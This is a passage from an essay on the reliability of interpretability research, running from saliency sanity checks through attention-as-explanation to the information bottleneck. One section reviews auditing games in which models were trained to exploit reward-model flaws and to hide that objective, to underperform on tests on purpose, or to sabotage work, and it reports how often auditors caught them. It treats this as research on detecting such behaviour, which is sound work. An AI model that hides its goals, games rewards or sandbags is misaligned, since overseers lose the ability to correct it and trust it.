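Jonas and Kording first removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not for others. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong belongs to something like an adder that the game happened to need, though the test makes it look specific to Donkey Kong.

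Other methods gave similar results. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct connection with it. A method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall. Reducing all the activity to six components revealed the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Much of this is true, but none of it shows that the chip works by following instructions.

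The comparison is a little unfair to neuroscience. Jonas and Kording applied the methods naively, and they thought removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also warned against generalising from chips to brains. But a chip with one type of transistor and no random noise should be easier to understand than a brain, and Jonas and Kording had complete data. Interpretability researchers have equally complete data, and ablating part of a network is the same experiment as removing a transistor. Their one advantage is that they can choose prompts that isolate a task, as Wang and colleagues did with indirect objects.

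### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most to a network's answer, such as the pixels that made it answer "bird". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map that explains a network should change when the network's weights change, because the weights contain everything the network has learned.

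Suppose a network computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 from a picture with two pixels, x1 and x2, using weights of 3 and −1. The simplest map shows how steeply the output rises with each pixel, which here is (3, −1). If we replace the weights with random values of 0.5 and 2, the map becomes (0.5, 2), as it should. Another method multiplies each slope by the pixel's brightness. If the first pixel has a brightness of 4 and the second is black (0), this map is (12, 0) before the change and (2, 0) after it. The first pixel stands out both times because the map partly copies the picture.

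The same thing happened with real pictures. Adebayo's team randomised a trained network layer by layer, starting from the output. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the maps for a photograph of a bird. The plain slopes changed a great deal, but when the method multiplied them by brightness, the bird's outline remained visible throughout. In a second test, the team trained networks on pictures with random labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that many methods still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero, although the network could only guess the digit. Only two of the methods fully passed both tests.

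Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the results depend on how researchers randomise the weights. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld showed in 2021 that they also depend on the data, and *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) concludes from this that researchers should not rank saliency methods by these tests alone. Still, a map that hardly changes when researchers randomise the network's weights is a poor guide to what the network had learned.

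Labels for sparse autoencoder features can fail in the same way. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers of similar size. For each autoencoder, a language model labelled 100 features and used each label to judge whether the right words had been marked in new passages. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control that replaced every word with fresh random numbers each time it appeared, scores were close to chance.

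The control shows that high scores can come from patterns already in the input. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but the word "serendipitous" still enters it as the same list of numbers every time, and the random layers preserve much of that pattern. An autoencoder can then find the pattern, and a language model can label it correctly.

The scores did not capture one difference between the features of trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, so that a feature that responds to one word scores 0 bits and one that responds equally to eight words scores 3. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they mostly responded to one word or a few. The usual scores also separated trained from random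 models better when the models were small. Autoencoders may still find something in trained models, but the study shows that a high average score for their labels is not evidence that they have.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. With a threshold that lets through 5% of pure noise, 1,000 tests produce about 50 false discoveries.

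Méloux and colleagues, who named their paper after the fish, got a similar result by looking for signs of positive and negative film reviews in a BERT model with random weights. They distinguish four ways in which an interpretability finding can go wrong:

- Estimation error: the finding depends on chance, for instance on the sample of text or the number of things tested. The salmon is an example.
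- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the kind the researchers allow fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: researchers show that a probe can read a property from the activations, then report that the network computes it.

Allowing for the number of tests gets rid of the salmon's emotions, but it doesn't fix a mismatch between measurement and claim. For that, researchers need a better comparison than guessing. Suppose a probe on a trained network can tell positive from negative reviews 80% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. We then train the same kind of probe on 100 copies of the network with random weights. They average 77%, and 12 of them reach 80% or more. The chance of doing this well if training had made no difference is estimated as

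p = (1 + random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + all random networks) = 13/101 ≈ 0.13

The trained network scores 30 points above guessing but only 3 points above random networks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random networks score so well because the probe itself learns the task, and each word still enters the network as the same numbers every time.

When Méloux and colleagues ran this comparison on BERT with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the words.

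The same test can also support a claim. In a small Pythia model, a linear probe could account for about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates from the embeddings of their names alone. After the embeddings passed through random layers, this fell to about 38%. Trained layers did better than random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was far too large to be luck. So the model had learned some geography beyond what was in the embeddings. The test also takes little compute, because 20 random networks are enough for p to fall to 1/21, just below the usual 5% threshold.

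### When many explanations fit

A finding can pass all these controls even when other explanations fit just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation of a network that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or it can check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

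They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly after they had deleted the rest of the network. They then listed all 45,543 ways of labelling the circuits' neurons as logic gates that agreed with the activations, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started with two procedures for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the procedures' steps when activations were swapped between runs. Both procedures fitted the network perfectly, with 159 such matches in total.

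The same neuron can fit two labels. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its activation is their sum. It computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5.

Larger networks had more rival explanations in these experiments. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number. These counts overstate the disagreement, because two explanations that place the same procedure in different neurons count as incompatible. Nobody knows what the counts would be in a language model, where listing every explanation is impossible.

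Two explanations of a network that agree on every test so far may disagree on the next one. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both copy an input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A gives the right answers, and so does one containing only B. They are equally simple, so a preference for simple explanations can't choose between them. But if we force A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving the explanation that includes both. Physicists can describe the same motion using Newton's forces or using energies without worrying about which is correct, because both give the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues allow that someone who only wants to predict or control a network could be just as relaxed about having several explanations.

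Having several explanations is therefore harmless if they all predict the same results for anything anyone might do to the network. If their predictions differ, researchers should report every explanation that still fits and look for an experiment that distinguishes between them. A field can show that its understanding has grown by ruling out explanations, even if several remain. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did something like this with networks that had learned to combine shuffles.

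### Networks built to order

Researchers can test whether a method recovers the right explanation by writing the explanation first and building a network from it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. One program computes, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

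The compiler breaks the program into steps and works out which values each step can produce. Calculations on a single position become feed-forward blocks, and steps that move information between positions become attention heads. In this example, a feed-forward block marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and then an attention head averages the marks. The compiler arranges these parts in layers, gives each variable its own place in the activations and writes out the weights. Researchers can then test an interpretability method by comparing its explanation of the finished network with the program.

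In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover the original program from such weights. It recovered the exact program more than 30% of the time. More than 70% of its programs did the same job as the original, so many did that job with different code.

Compiled networks give each variable its own place, whereas trained networks seem to store many things in overlapping patterns. *InterpBench* (2024) offers 86 transformers that are meant to be more realistic. Researchers chose a circuit for each one, then trained the network by gradient descent to follow it. On these networks, a method that tests connections by patching them was much better at finding the true circuit than two methods that learn which parts to keep. It was about as good as one of the quick estimates that also did well on *MIB*.

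*InterpBench* argues that a method that fails on its networks won't work on the best language models. That is mostly fair, though a method might need the variety of a large model to work. Success on these networks is weaker evidence than failure, because the researchers chose circuits made of whole attention heads and similar parts, and a real network may not divide its work that way.

### Searching a model for a planted secret

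An auditing game is a similar test for whole language models. One group trains a model to do something undesirable, and another has to work out what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model learned from made-up documents about 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and it tailored its answers to them. They also trained it to hide its objective.

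| Team | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | The model's weights and its training data | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | No |

The winning teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The result suggests that more access helps, but four teams are too few to establish which kind of access matters most. The training data also contained documents describing the flaws, so a team that found those documents had largely found the answer. Auditors of an ordinary model cannot expect its training data to describe its flaws.

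Later that year an AI agent played the same game and, at its best, won 42% of the time, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The UK's AI Security Institute ran another game between two of its own teams. One team built models that deliberately did badly on tests, and the other tried to identify them.

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Two prompting tricks had revealed information about the original model's flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, but they almost never worked on the copy. The researchers found an autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited the flaws, but it was also active on chemistry and other technical subjects. Because they already knew what to look for, they couldn't say whether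 the feature would have helped someone who didn't.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the single secret with 14, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They planted each one in four ways, which made 56 models. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. The table shows how often one of the ten was right.

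| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Completions of plain text, with a second AI writing the openings | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes as if it were the user, with help from a second AI | 53.2% |
| Answers that begin with words chosen by a second AI | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

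The best tools did not look inside the model, and some tools made the agent worse. Models that the agent steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Sparse autoencoders sometimes helped. For one version of a model that was biased against AI regulation, they raised the number of successful investigations from 1 to 8 out of 16, though two of the best prompting tools raised it to 15. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems. This was useful evidence, but the agent didn't know what to do with it and went on asking general questions about coding.

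*AuditBench* doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so its success rates don't show how often an auditor would accuse an innocent model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two innocent models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A human auditor, helped by an automated agent, identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own report and scores pointed to only one of the saboteurs. It had detected the other two behaving badly in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when summarising thousands of them. This was an easy test because none of the saboteurs had been trained to hide what it was doing.

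### From planted to unplanted behaviour

*AuditBench* gives some reason to doubt that these successes carry over to behaviour nobody planted, because they carried over poorly even between different ways of planting a behaviour. The agent succeeded 51.3% of the time, averaged over the tools, with models that had learned their secret from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. It succeeded only 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training, and for these models no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that training a model on one narrow topic changes a small, readable part of its activations. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may leave no such trace.

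Unplanted faults could also be easier to find. People don't usually train models to hide them, and the agent often spotted flattery just by talking to the model. So we can't infer from success on planted faults whether auditors would do better or worse on unplanted ones. Anthropic has used methods from the 2025 game in audits of its own products. Those audits can find real problems, but we can't calculate a success rate from them because nobody has a complete list of the problems to be found.

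Emergent misalignment would make a better test. The researchers who trained GPT-4o on insecure code knew how they had trained it, but they had not chosen the hostility to humans that resulted. Auditors could investigate such models without being told about the training. For released models, they could publish the faults they expect and compare them with those that users report over the following year.

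## Expert judgement, citations and the feeling of understanding

For most claims about neural networks, nobody has a test with a known answer, so people often ask experts. Experts disagree widely about how much they understand, and in the last few studies that had them forecast results, many did little better than chance. Someone who says "I understand this" is partly reporting a feeling, and psychologists have found that this feeling is often wrong.

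### Zips and can openers

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil at Yale University tested how well people judge their own understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to use a seven-point scale and then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. After each stage, they rated their original understanding again.

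The ratings fell sharply each time, and many participants were shocked by their own ignorance. One experiment had only 16 Yale students, according to the encyclopaedia article *Illusion of explanatory depth*, but the effect recurred across several studies. People judged their knowledge of national capitals, film plots and cooking pasta much more accurately. People notice at once when they don't know a capital, but they can mistake a partial explanation of how a zip works for a complete one.

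Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people think they know things about an object that they could find out only by looking at it. People also mistake knowing what a part does for knowing how it does it. An interpretability researcher who learns that an attention head copies names can make the second mistake by feeling that this explains how the head copies them.

Other psychologists have questioned how much of the drop comes from people discovering their ignorance. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suggested that ambiguous instructions may inflate the first ratings. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, for example, that people may take "How does this work?" to mean "How do I use it?" Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also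 lowers people's ratings of unrelated things, so some of the drop may be a general loss of confidence. Whatever the cause, confidence that falls so easily is weak evidence of understanding.

### Scientists have the feeling too

An explanation that feels right may be wrong. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argued that the feeling of understanding is a kind of confidence, which hindsight strengthens. The physician Galen was presumably satisfied when he blamed melancholy on black bile. Darwin and Perrin were also satisfied with their explanations, and they were right. Trout worried that people stop looking for an explanation once they have this feeling.

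Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, notes that Trout relied on evidence of general overconfidence, which some psychologists dispute. Rozenblit and Keil's finding avoids that dispute because their participants were overconfident mainly about explanations. Ylikoski expects scientists to have the same problem. The participants could eventually compare their answers with an expert's, but scientists working on an open question cannot. Journals also have detailed rules for reporting data and methods, but none for explanations. These are good reasons to suspect that scientists overestimate their understanding, but they don't show how often.

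Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, list nine illusions. One is believing that you understand something because you can predict it, and their example is Isaac Newton. In the 1690s he worked out which was most likely: at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, or at least three from eighteen. He correctly calculated that it was the first, at 67% against 62% and 60%. But his explanation divided the dice into groups of six and required a six from each group, when two sixes can come from the same group. If the dice were loaded to show a six a quarter of the time, his explanation would still imply that the first option was the most likely, although the second would be more likely (84% against 82%).

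*Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) questions whether scientists generally suffer from such illusions. Heck argues that all explanations are incomplete, and that a scientist who treats her explanation as provisional need not be fooled by it. He recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions before they see the results. An interpretability researcher could do this by writing down which new sentences should activate a neuron before running them through the network.

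### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed why that would be worthwhile. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences among questions on Quora asked what songs mean, those from Wikipedia began with the date of an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case. Each collection suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

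To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections of text. They did not know whether a set contained top activators or a random sample. Some of the top activators were for random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
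| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Arbitrary directions looked as meaningful as real neurons. For each neuron, the annotators found 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections.

BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of text occupies its own region. The sentences furthest in any direction within a collection will therefore have something in common, even if the direction doesn't represent that feature. Towns on a map are similar, because neighbouring towns resemble each other. The most north-easterly towns in France tend to have Germanic names, and those in Spain have Catalan ones, but "north-east" doesn't mean Germanic or Catalan. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, while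 another reported 40 in 25.

The neurons still had some consistent meaning. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose. Chance would produce far fewer such pairs. But nobody could have identified these relationships by reading a neuron's top ten sentences from one collection.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses a varied collection of text to guard against the problem when studying neurons tied to a particular next word. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responds most strongly to only one kind of text.

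### What citations and surveys measure

If researchers can't trust their own sense of understanding, we could look at whether other people use their findings. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) did this for research on language processing in *From Insights to Actions*. They collected the papers from two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, along with every paper that those papers cited or that cited them, 185,384 in total. They defined interpretability broadly, to include any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work inside. A program sorted most of the papers by topic, and it was right 78% and 88% of the time on two sets of papers with known topics.

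Other researchers often cite interpretability papers. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation. Most of the citations came from outside interpretability, although this was also true of other topics. Among papers from outside the field that relied heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, over a third proposed new methods.

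Interpretability research had less influence on the best-known papers on other topics. Of the 50 most cited, 28 did not rely heavily on any interpretability paper. These figures are rough because they use an automatic label from the search service Semantic Scholar to determine what counts as relying heavily.

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability, and 133 of the 138 called interpretability work important. 

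Most respondents thought that progress in language processing would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. They considered it most important for research on bias and reasoning, while 31% said it was not important for engineering large language models. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. They may know its weaknesses better, or outsiders may read only its best papers.

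The sample was not representative. Doctoral students made up 41% of it, and only five respondents were full professors. People who care about interpretability were probably more likely to answer. The survey deliberately left "progress" undefined, so two people who gave the same answer may have meant different things.

Citations measure use, and people can use a finding that is wrong. Mosbach and colleagues name the paper that introduced ROME as an example of influential work with a practical method. A citation of that paper counts the same whether the citing researchers used its editing method or repeated its claim about where models store facts, which later experiments undermined.

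Reviewers' opinions have a similar limitation. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop had at least one reviewer who called them insufficiently actionable. This figure reflects judgements of usefulness, not truth, and it depends on how many reviewers each paper had. If each of three reviewers independently objected to 8% of papers, about 22% of papers would receive at least one objection.

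### A scorecard for four families of methods

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, rate methods instead of papers. They ask whether a method's claims are falsifiable, whether it finds the same mechanism on repeated runs and unfamiliar inputs (reproducibility), and whether it can predict how a model will behave.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
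|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which must decide using concepts that experts have named | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention, or how much a model draws on each word | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

They conclude that no family meets all three standards. The ratings are their own judgements, and they don't say who rated each method, what separates a "maybe" from a "no", or what evidence lies behind each rating. They support some ratings better than others. For sparse autoencoders, they cite evidence that the features depend on the training data, including a refusal feature that researchers found in chats but that failed on web text. They hardly discuss probing, which has the best ratings. If every "maybe" became a "yes", probing would meet all three standards and the conclusion would be false.

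Falsifiability is also a property of claims more than of methods. The claim "Neuron 221 detects questions about songs" was falsifiable, and testing it on sentences from Wikipedia showed it was false. The scorecard omits activation patching, which researchers have tested more severely than most methods. Because the scorecard rates methods at only one point in time, it also can't show whether they have improved. Measuring improvement would require several people to independently rate methods from different years, using the same written rules.

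Lee and colleagues' scorecard, the survey and the actionability paper also have overlapping authors. Mosbach and Mor Geva worked on both the survey and the actionability paper, and Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez worked on both the actionability paper and the scorecard. All three works agree that the field needs better standards, but this is weaker evidence than if three independent groups had written them.

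### When AI systems hold the explanation

AI systems already label neurons and search models for hidden faults. If an agent labelled every neuron in a model, tested the labels and used them to repair faults, but nobody read its notes, it wouldn't be obvious whether the field understood more.

It would if understanding is just competence. Queloz and Beckmann attribute a similar view to the philosopher Philipp Koralus, who they say thinks competence is what matters about understanding. Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability that people demonstrate by controlling, predicting or explaining something, regardless of what goes on in their heads. An agent could do all three. Its notes would be a usable record if other agents could use them to repair the next model, even if no person could follow them.

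Queloz and Beckmann think people need more than a record of past successes. Those successes are a small sample, often from routine conditions, so people look for signs of understanding when deciding whom to trust in unfamiliar conditions. They also want to learn from whoever understands. Queloz and Beckmann call it "opaque understanding" when a system predicts well but in a form too complex for people to follow. People can't easily question such a system about its reasons or learn from it.

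On Dellsén's account, the agent's notes would count as progress only if they were public and enabled people to understand more. Orgad and colleagues' standard also requires people to make the decisions, so repairs that an agent decided on and carried out alone would not make its findings actionable.

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. Scientists might mistake a tool's accurate predictions for their own understanding. They might also believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tool can test, or think the tool is free of any point of view. Messeri and Crockett based their argument on earlier research, including Rozenblit and Keil's, and not on an experiment with scientists who use AI.

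Someone could run such an experiment on interpretability researchers. One group would study a network with the agent's notes and another without them. Both groups would then predict, without the notes, what happens when someone changes parts of the network that neither group has examined. If the first group still did better without the agent, its members would have learned something from the notes. If it did better only while it could consult the agent, the field would have gained a capable tool, but its members would not understand the network any better.

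A usable record is enough for someone who only needs a model repaired, but it shows that a field understands more only if people can use it to answer new questions and check the answers. After mathematicians had a certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI in November 2026, three of them proposed working on a version that people could read.

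## What became of four well-known claims

Experts can misjudge what they understand, but anyone can look up what became of their published claims years later. Other researchers have repeatedly tested four well-known claims about neural networks: that attention weights explain a network's answers, that networks learn by discarding information about their inputs, that a two-step copying mechanism lets language models learn from a prompt, and that a network trained on lists of Othello moves keeps track of the board.

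A case history can show how evidence misled or helped people, but not how often that happens. Famous claims are not a random sample, because they attract critics and supporters that ordinary claims don't. Researchers also publish failures less often than successes. Suppose ten teams try to repeat a finding. Four succeed and all publish, while six fail and only one publishes. Readers then see four successes and one failure, even though most of the attempts failed.

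It is easy to find reasons for a verdict once the outcome is known, so the tests of whether a claim held up should come first:

- Independent repetition: people outside the original team get the same result. Méloux and colleagues recall why neuroscientists came to care about this, after different groups had analysed the same data to answer the same question and got different results.
- New models: the claim is also true of networks that its authors did not study.
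- Survival of controls: the evidence disappears when it should, for example in a network with random weights, and doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of measurement.
- Use by others: people build on the claim. This is the weakest test, since batch normalisation was useful for years with a wrong explanation.

### Attention weights as explanations

Attention entered language processing in 2014 as an aid to translation. A network that reads a text produces a list of numbers for each word, h1, h2 and so on. The attention mechanism gives each word a weight α between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the network bases its answer on the weighted sum

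h = α1·h1 + α2·h2 + α3·h3 + …

Researchers began to highlight the words with the largest attention weights and present them as the reasons for the answer. By 2016, one paper had described attention as "an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested this assumption, which one of them had made in earlier work. They trained networks on tasks such as judging film reviews and finding diagnoses in hospital notes. Most of the networks used a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, so the numbers for each word can carry information about all the other words.

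"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how steeply the output changes with the word (the slope), and how much the output changes when the word is deleted. It scored agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On film reviews, τ between attention and slope was 0.37, so they agreed on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The slope and deletion measures usually agreed better with each other than with attention. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, τ between attention and slope rose to about 0.65.

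"Attention is not Explanation" shuffled the attention weights among the words, and the answer often barely changed. It also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. In one hostile review, the network attended mostly to "waste", but attending to "was" instead gave the same answer. This can happen because the BiLSTM has already mixed information from the surrounding words into the numbers for each word. If the numbers for "waste" and "was" would each give a score of −4, dividing attention between them differently doesn't change the result. The main exception was hospital notes that the network had classed as diabetic. A few words decided those cases, and moving attention away from them did change the answer.

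Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them, then searched for new weights separately for each text. No trained network had produced these new weights. They also argued that attention can be one explanation of an answer without being the only one.

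Some of the networks hardly needed attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave every word equal attention weight, the F1 score on one news task, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Shuffling the weights in such a network therefore shows little about whether attention can explain the predictions of networks that do need it.

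They then gave attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights mark the important words, they should help this network too. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews | Single sentences from reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
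| Copied from the BiLSTM network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Copied from a network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The BiLSTM's weights worked better in the simple network than the ones it learned for itself, so they contain information about which words matter. But this does not show that the BiLSTM's own answers depended on those words. To get the weights in the last row, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to give the usual answers with unusual attention, and they succeeded. On film reviews, one such network scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. The new weights differed less from the original ones than those Jain and Wallace had found, so the reply confirmed Jain and Wallace's main result in a milder form. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention may still offer plausible explanations, but that nobody should assume it gives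 the one faithful account.

Neither side had tested the models that people now use. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that the debate was mostly about BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, whereas a transformer has many heads in many layers. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reported that the trained adversary did not carry over to question answering or to judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) judged the matter unsettled, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls it contested.

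Recent experiments suggest, more narrowly, that some heads are informative and researchers have to find out which. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tried to identify which parts of a prompt had influenced a language model's answer. Averaging attention over all heads worked badly for one of their models, so they removed random parts of 2,000 training prompts, 32 times each, and used the effects to learn a weight for each head. On new prompts, the weighted heads predicted the effect of removing text about as well as methods that need dozens of removals for every answer.

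Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, built a test with known answers. They gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned, such as one placing a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara, and checked whether the highlighted words could be used to tell if an answer came from the passage or from memory. A standard attention method removed about 9% of the uncertainty. The best method overall used the attention head that did most to favour the model's answer over its rival. When two passages competed, it removed about 25% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used. That is still modest, and the method may have an unfair advantage because it picks a head after seeing the model's answer.

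The general claim failed in control tests and on new models. Researchers can still use a head's attention as a clue, but they need interventions to show which heads are worth reading.

### The information bottleneck

The second claim was more ambitious, because it offered to explain why deep networks work on inputs they have never seen. It uses mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If four inputs are equally common and a layer reveals only which half of them the input came from, the layer has 1 bit of information about the input. Naftali Tishby and colleagues had proposed in 1999 that a good summary T of an input X should make this quantity as small as possible:

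I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

Here Y is the correct answer and β sets how much predicting it matters. The summary should keep only the information in the input that helps predict the answer. The name "information bottleneck" comes from this restriction.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured both quantities for every layer during training. Their network had 12 binary inputs, which allow 4,096 possible patterns. It had up to seven hidden layers, the narrowest with two neurons. The neurons used tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To calculate the information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated all activations in the same bin as identical. They repeated the calculation with 50 random starts.

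Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a network's layers gain information about the answer during a short fitting phase, then lose information about the input during a much longer compression phase. They attributed the loss to random noise in training, which arises because each update uses only a sample of the data. They believed that compression was largely why networks don't overfit. The pair left larger problems for later work but were "convinced that our analysis and observations are general".

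Saxe, Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code and saw the same two phases (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019; first version 2018). When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the max(0, x) step that most networks use, the compression phase disappeared from all the ReLU layers. It was also missing from larger ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits, where they estimated information with a different method.

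A single neuron shows why. Suppose it multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh, and the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 are equally common. Training usually makes weights larger. The third column uses the 30 bins, and the last uses 100 bins between 0 and 10 for a ReLU neuron with the same weight.

| Weight | Outputs with tanh | Measured information, tanh | Measured information, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
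| 0.01 | −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | −0.76, −0.46, 0.46, 0.76 | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 5 | −1.0000, −0.9999, 0.9999, 1.0000 | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

With tanh, the measured information rises and then falls, as in the two phases. But the true figure is always 2 bits, because the neuron's four outputs differ from one another in every row. The measured figure falls because a large weight makes tanh push the outputs towards −1 and 1, where the measurement's outermost bins lump them together. The network itself doesn't use these bins. ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs for 1 and 2 move further apart as the weight grows.

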